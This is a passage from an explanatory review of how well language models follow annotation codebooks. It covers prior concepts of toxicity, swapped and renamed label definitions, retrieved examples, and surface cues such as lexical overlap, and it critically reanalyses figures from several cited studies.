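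Suppose 10 of 100 messages attack someone's race, religion or other identity, 20 contain other insults, and 70 are harmless. A model whose prior concept of toxicity covers all insults marks 30 messages as toxic. Under the games definition, it labels all 100 correctly, even if it ignores the definition. If it marks the same 30 messages under the hate speech definition, its accuracy falls to 80%, and only a third of the messages it marks are hate speech.

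### Measuring a prior concept

Casanova and colleagues tried to measure how well a model's prior concept fits a dataset's definition. Their measure, definition-specific familiarity, takes four steps:

1. Ask the model to describe in its own words what content counts as toxic (or hateful, or offensive).
2. Use an embedding model to turn this description into a list of numbers, a, and the dataset's definition into another list, b.
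3. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), which is close to 1 if the texts have similar meanings.
4. Repeat this with five other embedding models and average the results.

They did this for nine models and six datasets of posts from social media, games, news sites and forums, which gave 54 model-dataset pairs. The models also labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset with only the category name in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers tested memorisation by asking the models to continue the posts, and scored the continuations in three ways.

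| Measure | Raw correlation with accuracy | Correlation after controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Definition-specific familiarity | +0.74 | +0.41 |
| Memorisation: shared word sequences | −0.80 | −0.19 |
| Memorisation: similarity of individual words' meanings | −0.76 | −0.15 |
| Memorisation: similarity of overall meaning | −0.71 | −0.16 |

The raw correlations seem to show that memorising posts makes a model much worse at labelling them, which would be very strange. They mislead because the datasets differ in difficulty. These are the averages for six of the models on five of the datasets:

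| Dataset | Shared word sequences | Familiarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameTox (game chat) | 0.001 | 0.784 | 90.2% |
| Twitter hate speech | 0.045 | 0.804 | 90.1% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 0.063 | 0.710 | 75.1% |
| Fox News comments | 0.061 | 0.652 | 72.3% |
| Jigsaw (forum comments) | 0.084 | 0.458 | 70.5% |

Across these five rows alone, accuracy correlates at about −0.84 with shared word sequences and +0.83 with familiarity. But the rows differ in many other ways. For example, Jigsaw's definition is a single sentence about rude comments that drive people out of a discussion, while the others are longer. Its shortness may lower its similarity to any model's description, and Jigsaw's comments may be hard to label for unrelated reasons.

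The partial correlation in the last column of the first table deals with this by comparing models only within a dataset, where the texts and the definition are the same for every model. In effect, it subtracts the dataset's average from each model's scores and correlates what is left. The partial correlation for familiarity is +0.41, so familiarity accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41 squared). The memorisation results are small enough to be due to chance.

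### Other explanations for the correlation

Casanova and colleagues conclude that the fit between concept and definition matters more for annotation than memorised text does, although they acknowledge that their findings are correlational. Comparing models within a dataset controls for differences between datasets, but not between models. A more capable model may both describe hate speech better and label posts more accurately, without one causing the other. The 54 pairs also provide less evidence than 54 independent pairs would, because the same nine models appear in every dataset. The reported p-value of 0.003 is about what one gets by treating the pairs as independent.

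When the prompt included the dataset's definition, the correlation fell to +0.25 (p = 0.085), as we would expect if the definition partly replaces the prior concept. With four labelled examples instead, the correlation rose to +0.62, even though examples should also make the prior concept less important. General ability may explain that rise better, since capable models probably learn more from examples. For irony and subjectivity, the correlation was +0.34, but 18 pairs are too few to rule out chance.

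The measure also relies on what a model can state, which may leave out rules the model applies correctly. The imaginary coder Nadia, for example, applied an exclusion correctly but left it out of her written definition. Embeddings may also miss exclusions. "Toxic posts include general insults" and "toxic posts exclude general insults" share a topic and nearly all their words, so they may get similar embeddings even though they lead to opposite labels for general insults.

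The conclusion about memorisation is even weaker. The test covered only the posts, not their labels, and the models could hardly continue the posts. Average scores for shared word sequences were 0.084 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. With so little memorised text, the study couldn't show much about the effect of memorisation.

The nine models averaged 80.3% accuracy when given only the category name and 82.0% when given the dataset's definition. Most of their success therefore didn't depend on the definition, which is more direct evidence that their prior concepts matter.

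Definitions can help much more when a codebook makes finer distinctions. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models sort news reports into 15 kinds of political action. Under the codebook, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it is a concession. The average F1 across categories rose from 0.457 with only the category names to 0.633 with a detailed codebook. When the researchers merged the 15 categories into cooperation and conflict, the detailed codebook raised F1 only from 0.893 to 0.914. The models' own concept of conflict already roughly matched the codebook's, but the word "protest" doesn't convey the rule about hunger strikes.

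### Errors that prompting did not correct

If a model's prior concept leads to a wrong label, a better prompt might correct it. Casanova and colleagues tested this on errors that models made when the prompt gave only the category name. With more information in the prompt, the models corrected 34.8% of these errors, a share the researchers call the rescue rate. The researchers take this as a sign that what models learned in training limits what prompts can do.

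The 34.8% doesn't measure how well correct instructions work, because it pools several kinds of prompt. The published counts fit eight prompts per error, and five of those would have contained a definition from another dataset. But we can estimate the rate for the correct definition from two other results. Adding it changed 11.3% of the labels and raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Because the labels were yes or no, every change either corrected an error or created one:

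corrected + created = 11.3

corrected − created = 1.7

The definition therefore corrected the labels of 6.5% of the texts and made those of another 4.8% wrong. Since 19.7% of the models' labels were wrong to begin with, it corrected about a third of the errors (6.5 / 19.7 = 33%), so the pooled figure is roughly right. The definition also had more influence than the small gain in accuracy suggests, because it changed about one label in nine.

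Confident errors were harder to correct. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and prompting corrected 51.8% of errors with a confidence of 60 to 70 but only 20.8% of those above 90. In a separate test, the researchers gave six models three chances to correct their errors, first showing them examples, then adding the definition, and finally asking them to reconsider. The models corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the confident ones. Their earlier answers stayed in the conversation, which may have made the models more likely to repeat them.

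Some of these stubborn errors may be mistakes in the annotators' labels. If annotators wrongly labelled a harmless post toxic, a model that understands the definition will confidently disagree, and a better prompt shouldn't change its answer. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for such mistakes in four datasets about whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers reviewed the texts on which a group of models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. They concluded that 6 to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disagreements were mistakes in the original labels.

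Toxicity datasets have similar problems. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four experienced annotators rechecked 91 reader comments from German newspapers for hate speech. All four rejected the existing label for five comments. Each also found that some comments lacked the context needed for a judgement, with counts ranging from 18 to 45 across the annotators.

Even a modest number of wrong labels in the toxicity datasets would affect the share of errors that the definition corrects. If 6% of the labels were wrong, and the models labelled those texts correctly both with and without the definition, only 13.7% of the models' labels would really have been wrong. The definition would then have corrected 47% of those errors (6.5 / 13.7) instead of 33%.

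Casanova and colleagues repeated the test on a forum dataset designed to reduce annotators' bias about identity groups, and the models corrected 25 to 38% of their errors. That makes this bias an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes. The nine models are old, mostly from 2024, and current ones may be easier to correct.

### Swapping the definitions

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong datasets. The narrow definitions count only attacks on someone's identity, while the broad ones include sarcasm or general rudeness. The second column below is the share of texts the models marked as toxic minus the share that are toxic according to the reference labels.

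| Definition in the prompt | Over- or under-marking, in points | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech (narrow) | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech (narrow) | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| GameTox toxicity (medium) | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| OLID offensive language (medium) | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity (broad) | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity (broad) | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

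The models marked fewer texts when given narrow definitions and more when given broad ones, so they were clearly using the definitions to some extent. Their confidence stayed between 85 and 91%, about the same as with the correct definition (88.1%). The researchers call this a calibration failure, although they add that a model needn't know when a definition is wrong for a dataset. If the question is whether a post fits the definition in the prompt, high confidence is reasonable, and Nadia would be just as confident. But a researcher who pastes in the wrong definition can't rely on low confidence to reveal the mistake.

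The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the researchers scored the answers against each dataset's original labels. If a model is given a hate speech definition and a game chat dataset, following the definition perfectly will lose it points on "you are awful at this" that it would have kept by ignoring the definition. High accuracy with a swapped definition could therefore mean that the model relied on its prior concept.

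The averages also cover different texts. The Fox News definition was the correct one for the Fox News comments, so its average as a swapped definition leaves out that dataset, which is one of the hardest. This may explain why its average is slightly higher than that of the correct definitions, at 82.6% against 82.0%.

Comparing definitions on a single dataset is fairer. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with the broad gaming definition to 78.4% with the Twitter hate speech definition. The Twitter definition worked well there because it also requires an attack on someone's identity, so it was hardly a wrong definition. The best definition may also depend on the model. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke published definitions into 14 elements and found that more specific definitions affected three models' scores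 differently.

Other experiments used false definitions. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 false definitions of hate speech, offensive language and normal speech. Its agreement with the reference labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.44 to 0.31. We would expect a much larger drop if GPT-4 had fully followed the false definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attached definitions to the wrong category names and found an even stronger tendency to keep to the original labels.

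Language models have long had trouble overriding the usual meaning of a word. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Small models beat random guessing on tasks like this, but many of the largest scored at or below chance, perhaps because they had learned the usual meanings more firmly.

More recent models can apply a new meaning, but they may not stick to it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told a medium-sized Qwen model to interpret one word as another, using 870 word pairs. If the model was told that "letter" meant "mouse", it should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from about 0% to 59%. But when a sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the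 question, the model went back to preferring the usual word. News reports use "protest" in its ordinary sense, so a report could weaken a codebook's definition in the same way, although this experiment didn't test that.

### When the codebook leaves something out

A model may also use its prior concept to fill gaps in a codebook. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith imagine a researcher whose whole codebook is "Classify as protest: yes/no". A human coder would soon ask whether strikes count, but a model just returns plausible labels, so the researcher may never notice that they needed to decide.

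Four real codebooks differ on such questions: CAMEO, the Crowd Counting Consortium's guidelines, and the codebooks of ACE (a programme for extracting information from text) and ACLED (a widely used dataset on conflict and protest).

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by protesters | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts, as a riot | Counts |
| Labour strikes | Count | Don't count on their own | Count | Not recorded |
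| Minimum size | "A large number" | Three people | None | None |

Halterman and Keith distinguish two kinds of error. An error of definition occurs when the researcher means to exclude riots from protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence and a coder labels a riot as a protest. An error of application occurs when the codebook excludes violence and the coder labels the riot as a protest anyway. Better models make fewer errors of application, but they have no access to a rule the researcher hasn't written down.

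A simulation shows how errors of definition affect a study's results. It uses only simulated events and labels, with no texts or language models. A peaceful protest raises an outcome, such as the vote against the government, by 1, and a violent event lowers it by 5. Based on the published probabilities, about 14.4% of the events are peaceful protests that fit the researcher's definition, and 5% are violent.

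With an incomplete codebook that doesn't mention violence, annotators label both kinds of event as protests. The average effect of an event labelled "protest" is then

(0.144 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5)) / (0.144 + 0.05) = −0.54

A researcher would conclude that peaceful protests hurt the opposition, when in fact they help it. The estimates plotted in the paper are less extreme and stay positive, which would fit a violence effect of −0.5 instead of −5. With −0.5, the formula gives about 0.61, still well below the true effect of 1.

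Halterman and Keith varied the simulated model's error rate from 20% down to 0 and combined its 10,000 labels with 1,000 expert labels, using a correction method related to prediction-powered inference. With the complete codebook, the estimates centred on the true effect and became more precise as the model's error rate fell. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates stayed biased even when the model applied it without error.

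The correction fails because it treats the expert labels as the truth. For a simple count of protests, it works like this:

corrected share = model's share − (model's share − experts' share) = experts' share

The experts also used the incomplete codebook, so they labelled 19.4% of the events as protests instead of 14.4%. The correction moves the model's estimate towards 19.4%, however good the model is.

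The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often real codebooks have gaps that matter. It also assumes that the model and the experts fill the gap in the same way. A real model's prior concept of protest might exclude riots, as the researcher meant to. Its labels would then be closer to the researcher's definition than the experts' labels, and the correction would make the estimate worse.

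Halterman and Keith suggest that a codebook is complete enough if two experts, working separately from the codebook alone, agree almost perfectly. Published codebooks can fall far short of this. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook for deciding whether politicians' statements about European Council summits claim credit, share it, shift blame or merely describe the outcome. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43, probably because the original team had settled some questions in discussion without recording the answers.

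When a model disagrees with the reference labels, Tai and Li recommend reading five to ten of the affected texts alongside the codebook. If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made a mistake. If it clearly supports the model's label, the reference label is suspect. If the rule is unclear or contradicts itself, the codebook needs rewriting, unless that would mean inventing a new criterion, which is a decision about the concept itself. They tried this with a Llama model on the summit codebook and the one for political violence in Pakistan. In both cases, after they rewrote the unclear rules, the model made fewer of the targeted errors on texts they hadn't used for the diagnosis.

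## Whether label names, definitions or examples decide the answer

An annotation prompt usually gives a model several ways to reach the same label. For example, a report might say that men from two villages fought over grazing land with sticks and axes. The codebook for the Pakistani violence data has a category named "riot", a definition that covers violent clashes between sizeable groups, and an example in which activists from two student organisations fight. A model could get the right label from any of these and score the same. Researchers have to make these parts of the prompt conflict to find out which one a model relies on.

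### Renamed categories and elephants

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith proposed a set of tests that do this. Here are four versions of the prompt for the village fight, with made-up replacement names:

| Change to the codebook | What the model reads | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Riot", then the definition of a riot | Riot |
| Meaningless names | "LABEL_9", then the definition of a riot | LABEL_9 |
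| Permuted names | "Terrorism", then the definition of a riot | Terrorism |
| Reversed order | The usual entries, starting with the last | Riot |

A model that relies on the definitions gets all four right. A model that relies on the names has to guess when the names are meaningless, and answers "riot" even when that name is paired with a different definition. The order of the entries shouldn't affect either model.

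Another test adds an absurd exclusion to a category: it "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant". The researchers also add the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the report. They then try every combination:

| | Ordinary report | Report that mentions elephants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary codebook | Riot | Riot |
| Codebook with the elephant rule | Riot | Not a riot |

A model that ignores the rule gets three of the four right. So does a model that drops the label whenever the text mentions an elephant, whether or not the codebook contains the rule. A model therefore passes only if it gets all four right.

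Halterman and Keith ran the tests on the Pakistani data with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Three could name a category when given its definition copied from the codebook, but all four were sensitive to the order of the categories. The two models that took the remaining tests, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did poorly on the elephant rule and did worse when the category names were meaningless or shuffled among the categories than when they were the ordinary ones.

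Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook to see how Mistral's score changed. The score is F1 averaged over the categories, with larger categories counting for more:

| What the prompt contained | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full codebook | 0.53 |
| Full codebook without the final reminder to answer with a label only | 0.42 |
| Names and definitions only | 0.20 |
| Names only | 0.29 |

Mistral did better with the label names alone than with names and definitions. Perhaps it wasn't applying the definitions, and the extra text only hurt its performance. But this is one model on one dataset, and the codebook as a whole clearly helped. The reminder helped too, although it contains almost no information about what the categories mean.

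He and colleagues found the same sensitivity to order in four small open models. Reversing the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook, which had given the highest F1, changed 21.2% of the labels on 312 reports. Each report has one reference label, so whenever the label changed, at least one answer was wrong. The models also did badly with permuted names, but He and colleagues caution that the instructions and some definitions still contained the original names.

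### Examples with the wrong labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels on the examples in few-shot prompts with random ones, and accuracy barely fell in 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples evidently helped mainly by showing what the texts and permitted labels looked like, and much less by showing which label went with which text.

Later work found that this depended on the model. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that every positive film review in the prompt had the label "negative". Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings, while the largest ones could follow the reversed labels. Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow reversed labels.

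The same year, *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* proposed to remedy this by training models on examples labelled with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar". The symbols have no relevant meaning, so the model has to work out from the examples what each one stands for. Models trained this way became better at following reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that open models of up to 12 billion parameters without such training still couldn't learn reversed labels from a few examples.

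### Definitions under other names

Mishra and colleagues combined these two lines of work in an audit of definitions, names and examples. They used the three datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared: news reports on US protests, the Pakistani reports, and sentences from party manifestos. The audit changed only each category's name, whereas swapping in another dataset's definition changes what belongs in the category.

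They gave every definition the name of a different category, in ten different arrangements for each dataset, and Mistral 7B labelled 1,000 texts under each arrangement. If a text fits the riot definition, which is now named "terrorism", the answer "terrorism" follows the definition and the answer "riot" keeps the original label. The last column below shows how often a label picked at random would follow the definition.

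| Dataset | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Gave another valid label | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 categories) | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Pakistani violence (12) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos (49) | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 2.0% |

Mistral's answers matched the reassigned definitions about as often as random labels would have. They matched the original labels much more often, especially on the US protest data, where names like "march" and "rally" are informative. On the Pakistani data, two thirds of its answers matched neither, so the problem there seems to be confusion more than reliance on the old names. Even with the ordinary codebook, its F1 was only about 0.55.

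A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 200 texts per dataset under a single rearrangement. It followed the definition on 24.5% of texts in each of the two news datasets, but on none of the 200 manifesto sentences. It kept the original label on 45 to 57% of texts.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on thousands of human-labelled texts from each dataset and repeated the audit. The table shows the change in percentage points:

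| | Mistral: followed the definition | Mistral: kept the original label | Llama: followed the definition | Llama: kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | −3.9 | +10.8 | −3.0 | +9.9 |
| Pakistani violence | −0.2 | +29.4 | +1.2 | +19.0 |
| Party manifestos | −0.1 | +7.8 | +2.0 | +4.6 |

Fine-tuning raised F1 under the ordinary codebook in all six cases, but it clearly raised definition adherence in only one, Llama on the manifestos, and by just two points. On the US protest data, both models became more accurate but less likely to follow the definitions.

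This makes sense because the training data always used the original labels, so a model could ignore the definitions without doing worse in training. Symbol tuning suggests a possible fix that Mishra and colleagues didn't try. If the category names changed from one training example to the next, a model would have to read the definitions to get the labels right.

### Retrieved examples and a simple vote

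Researchers can also raise accuracy with retrieval, in which a program finds the human-labelled texts most similar to each new text and adds them to the prompt as examples. Mishra and colleagues used 8 examples for each manifesto sentence, 10 for each US report and 20 for each Pakistani report.

They compared the result with a method that needs no language model to choose the label, called nearest-neighbour classification. It takes the same retrieved examples and picks their most common label. These are the F1 scores on the test texts for Mistral and for the vote:

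| | Codebook only | Codebook and retrieved examples | Vote among the same examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Pakistani violence | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Party manifestos | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 |

Retrieval raised Mistral's F1 by 0.226 on the Pakistani data, and the vote alone achieved 0.212 of that gain. On the manifestos, the vote achieved about three quarters of the gain. The labels of similar texts were therefore enough to get most of the improvement without using the codebook.

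This went wrong with a manifesto sentence from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, which said that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. The reference label was "market regulation", which only one of the eight retrieved examples had. The most similar example, about wanting a successful economy for Wales, was labelled "economic growth", and Mistral gave that label too.

The models improved most on the vote among the examples when the examples disagreed. On the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels had the most nearly equal support, Mistral was right 48% of the time and the vote 29%. When all the examples had the same label, however, copying that label would have been right 94% of the time, while Mistral was right only 83% of the time.

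To see what happens when examples and definitions conflict, Mishra and colleagues combined retrieval with the rearranged names. The table shows how well Mistral's answers matched the reassigned definitions:

| | Examples keep their old labels | Examples relabelled to match the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 0.023 | 0.497 |
| Pakistani violence | 0.025 | 0.704 |
| Party manifestos | 0.021 | 0.485 |

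Mistral could apply the strange new names fairly well when given relabelled examples, but this doesn't show that it had begun to use the definitions. Relabelling every example in the same way doesn't change how often the vote is right, so the vote would still score 0.649, 0.760 and 0.515, which is higher than Mistral's score on all three datasets.

The larger Llama gave the codebook more weight. In another experiment, the researchers left the codebook alone and swapped two common labels in the examples, such as "protest" and "rally". They then counted how many of the model's answers in those two categories switched to the other one:

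| | Llama 3.3 70B, examples only | Llama 3.3 70B, codebook and examples |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 69% | 20% |
| Pakistani violence | 89% | 79% |
| Party manifestos | 71% | 9% |

On two of the datasets, the codebook kept most of the mislabelled examples from misleading Llama. The category names may explain part of this effect, since the prompt without a codebook didn't list them. On the Pakistani data, where the swapped categories were "assassination" and "terrorism", the codebook made little difference, perhaps because the two are hard to tell apart.

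### Whether permuted names are a fair test

A research assistant given a codebook in which "terrorism" means a riot would suspect a mistake and might quietly correct it. The models may have done something similar. This is more likely because Mishra and colleagues moved the definitions without rewording them. In Halterman and Keith's version of the codebook, the definition begins "A riot is a violent clash", so it would still name a riot when placed under "terrorism".

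Even an assistant who knew the change was deliberate would probably work more slowly and make more mistakes. People take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour, and this task has the same kind of conflict. Mishra and colleagues describe their audit as a stress test and don't propose the rearranged codebooks for real use. They report no human baseline, so their results don't show how much better people would do.

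Meaningless names are a fairer test because they don't contradict anything, and many coding schemes already use numbers. Mishra and colleagues tried neutral names in prompts that swapped the definitions of two categories but kept the examples' old labels. On the US protest data, agreement with the definitions rose from 0.22 to 0.48 for Mistral and from 0.28 to 0.45 for the larger Llama. On the Pakistani data, it rose by only about 0.03 for each model. So familiar names were only part of the problem.

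Tai and Li replaced the label names with codes such as "L001", changing nothing else, and had Llama 3.3 70B label 573 Pakistani reports. Average F1 across the categories fell only from 0.720 to 0.689. On the codebook for statements about European summits, it rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.722. F1 for "riot" rose from 0.667 to 0.804 when the name was removed. The name may have led the model to apply a narrower definition than the codebook's, which also covers clashes between rival groups.

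This is the same model that followed only a quarter of the rearranged definitions in the Pakistani data. When a label's name is uninformative, the definition apparently provides most of the information the model needs, but when a familiar name conflicts with the definition, the model often follows the name. The evidence is imperfect because the definitions still contained words like "riot".

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested newer models on codebooks that economists had written for human coders. One codebook separates promises from empty talk in the chat messages of an economic game. The other two rate how many steps ahead a player is thinking, on scales that start at 0, so the label itself reveals very little. These are the accuracy figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

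| Prompt | Promises | Strategy in a voting game | Strategy in coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line descriptions | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Full codebook text, no examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| One-line descriptions and examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full codebook text and examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

The full text hardly helped with promises, which the model could already identify from the name, but it raised accuracy on the strategy tasks by more than 30 points. Examples could replace the text in the voting game, where the codebook supplied 13 for four levels, but only partly in the coordination games, where it supplied 5 for six levels. Extra reasoning was not a substitute for the text. With one-line descriptions, it raised accuracy by about 20 points in the coordination games but lowered it by 11.5 points in the voting game.

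These are good results for definitions, and they come from a much stronger model than those in the audit. But the researchers scored only messages on which two human coders had agreed. GPT-5.4's training data probably also covered this theory of strategic thinking, so the codebook may have worked partly by pointing to a concept the model had already learned. And because the definitions never conflicted with anything, the study can't show whether the model would follow them if they did.

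### Rewriting an unclear rule

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a definition by improving the definition, as they do in real projects. The audit by Tai and Li provides this kind of evidence, although it was designed to find defects in codebooks.

They began with the categories on which Llama 3.3 70B did worst. In the Pakistani data this was "other", with an F1 of 0.404. The model labelled 30% of the reports in this category as assassinations. When the researchers read some of these reports, they found a contradiction in the codebook. The definition of an assassination requires an attempt to kill a specific person, but a clarification applies the label whenever someone finds a body with bullet wounds. The entry for "other" also gave few positive conditions for using that label.

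Tai and Li rewrote both entries. An unexplained body now counts as an assassination only if the report indicates that someone singled out the victim, and otherwise it goes under "other". They then tested the new wording on 1,045 reports that they hadn't used to find the problem, first with Llama and then with Google's Gemma 4 31B:

| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Gemma, before | Gemma, after |
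|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.535 | 0.456 | 0.509 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.685 | 0.688 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.745 |

The changes for "other" and "riot" are statistically significant for both models, while those for "assassination" are not. Results for "riot" improved although nobody had edited its entry, probably because the new entry for "other" includes a note that clashes between groups are riots. Both models evidently responded to the wording of the codebook. The average score barely changed, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of these effects.

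Models can respond differently to the same codebook wording. One rule in the summit codebook classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as purely descriptive, even if they gave someone credit. Correcting this rule raised Llama's F1 for shared credit from 0.589 to 0.653 on new statements, but Gemma's stayed at about 0.60. Gemma's main problem was that it often mislabeled shared credit as a politician claiming credit alone. A clarification to address that problem raised Gemma's score to 0.645 but lowered Llama's to 0.624. A researcher who switches models therefore needs to test the codebook again.

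Some errors came from inconsistent reference labels rather than the codebook's wording. Tai and Li found six similar reports in which security forces attacked or destroyed the hideouts or houses of suspected militants or outlaws. The reference labels put three of them under attacks on civilians and three under attacks on armed groups, while Llama put all six under attacks on armed groups. They did not revise the codebook, because rewriting it to fit inconsistent labels would only have raised the score.

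Fine-tuning can raise the score in this way. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the Pakistani data, and it reached an F1 of 0.805 on attacks on civilians, compared with 0.597 for the much larger Llama using the original codebook. The smaller model may have learned distinctions that the coders made but never wrote down, and perhaps also patterns that have little to do with the definition. All three reports labelled as attacks on armed groups mention helicopter gunships, and none of the other three do.

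## Correct labels reached through surface cues

If a model learned from the Pakistani reports that helicopter gunships go with attacks on armed groups, it would be using a surface cue, because gunships aren't part of the definition. As long as the army used gunships only against armed groups, the model's labels would look the same as those of a model that checked who the target was. If a gunship fired on a village, the model relying on the cue would mislabel the attack.

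### When a cue is enough

For some categories, the surface cue and the definition are almost the same. Words like "superb" and "tedious" express the judgement that the labels "positive" and "negative" record, so a model can usually label a film review correctly from its tone alone. Pita argues that splitting such a category into finer conditions would add structure that the category doesn't have.

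Tone is a less reliable guide to stance, which is whether a text supports or opposes something. "This policy is reckless and will hurt working families" is negative in tone and opposes the policy. "Thank goodness someone finally stood up to this policy" also opposes it but sounds cheerful. A model that relies only on tone would label the first correctly and the second incorrectly, so its score would depend on how many texts in the test set express opposition in a cheerful tone.

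Moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds such as care, provides harder cases. Under Pita's reading, a text expresses care only if it presents a being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant and takes a stance towards it. A hospital's list of injuries is full of words about harm but doesn't meet the last two conditions.

Another kind of moral appeal is to authority. A text makes one if it takes a stance on obedience or order, judges whether someone is fit to hold power, or defends or rejects hierarchy or tradition as a value. Mentioning a president or disagreeing with a president's policy isn't enough. Words like "duty", "riot" and "disobey" are common in such texts, but also in political talk that makes no moral appeal to authority.

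Pita collects evidence that models have trouble with the authority category. When one team asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each moral foundation, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had labelled as authority. When another team showed it all the foundations at once, it applied the label far too often, and only 13 to 19% of its "authority" labels were right. In a third study, prompts without worked examples produced 96% more "authority" labels than people gave, while prompts with worked examples produced 38% fewer on the same texts. Labels for care stayed fairly stable across the three studies. These swings would make sense if the model relied on cues and the wording of the prompt changed how much each cue counted, but a model that was unsure where the category's boundary lay might behave the same way.

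### The judge and the actor

Before anyone used chatbots for annotation, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* how much a model can get right by relying on a surface cue. They studied models that judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by checking whether every important word in the second sentence also appears in the first.

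On MNLI, the dataset used to train the models, this cue gave the right answer for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for 261. A model that followed it would have been right on 89% of the pairs where it applied. About half of the exceptions had a "not" or similar word in the first sentence only. A model that treated those as a special case could have reached about 95% without working out who did what to whom.

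McCoy and colleagues therefore built a new test set in which the cue was right half the time and wrong half the time. "The actor was paid by the judge", for instance, doesn't imply "The actor paid the judge", although it contains every word of that sentence. They tested four models, including BERT, all of which had done well on the ordinary MNLI test. The models were almost always right when the cue was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

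A score that far below chance is strong evidence of a cue, because a model that was guessing would have got about half right. BERT did somewhat better than the others on a few kinds of sentence. It got 39% right when the first sentence had two subjects, as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't imply that the actor saw the doctor. But it got 0% right when the second sentence just swapped the subject and the object. Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects in grammar tests, so it probably had the information it needed and didn't use it.

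McCoy and colleagues also found that the models did better after training on examples like those in the new test. All four models are very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. But the reason they learned the cue still applies. Training rewards whatever gives the right answer on the training data, and if exceptions to the cue are rare, a model gains very little by learning to handle them.

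### Errors that depend on who is speaking

In real texts, which don't come in neat pairs like these, a cue can still show up in the pattern of a model's mistakes. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) draws on 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists hand-coded 789 of the interviews. The paper compares language models' coding with theirs on 19 of their codes, such as "religious aspirations", "low educational ambition" and "reliance on God".

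ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two versions of Llama 2 labelled each question and answer separately, using a definition of the code and four worked examples with reasons. For comparison, the researchers trained a small classifier for each code on the hand-coded interviews alone. The table leaves out the Llama models, which had lower F1 scores than ChatGPT.

| | ChatGPT | Small trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
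| Average F1 over the 19 codes | 0.414 | 0.542 |
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 96.9% |
| Codes where errors varied with the speaker | 10 | 1 |

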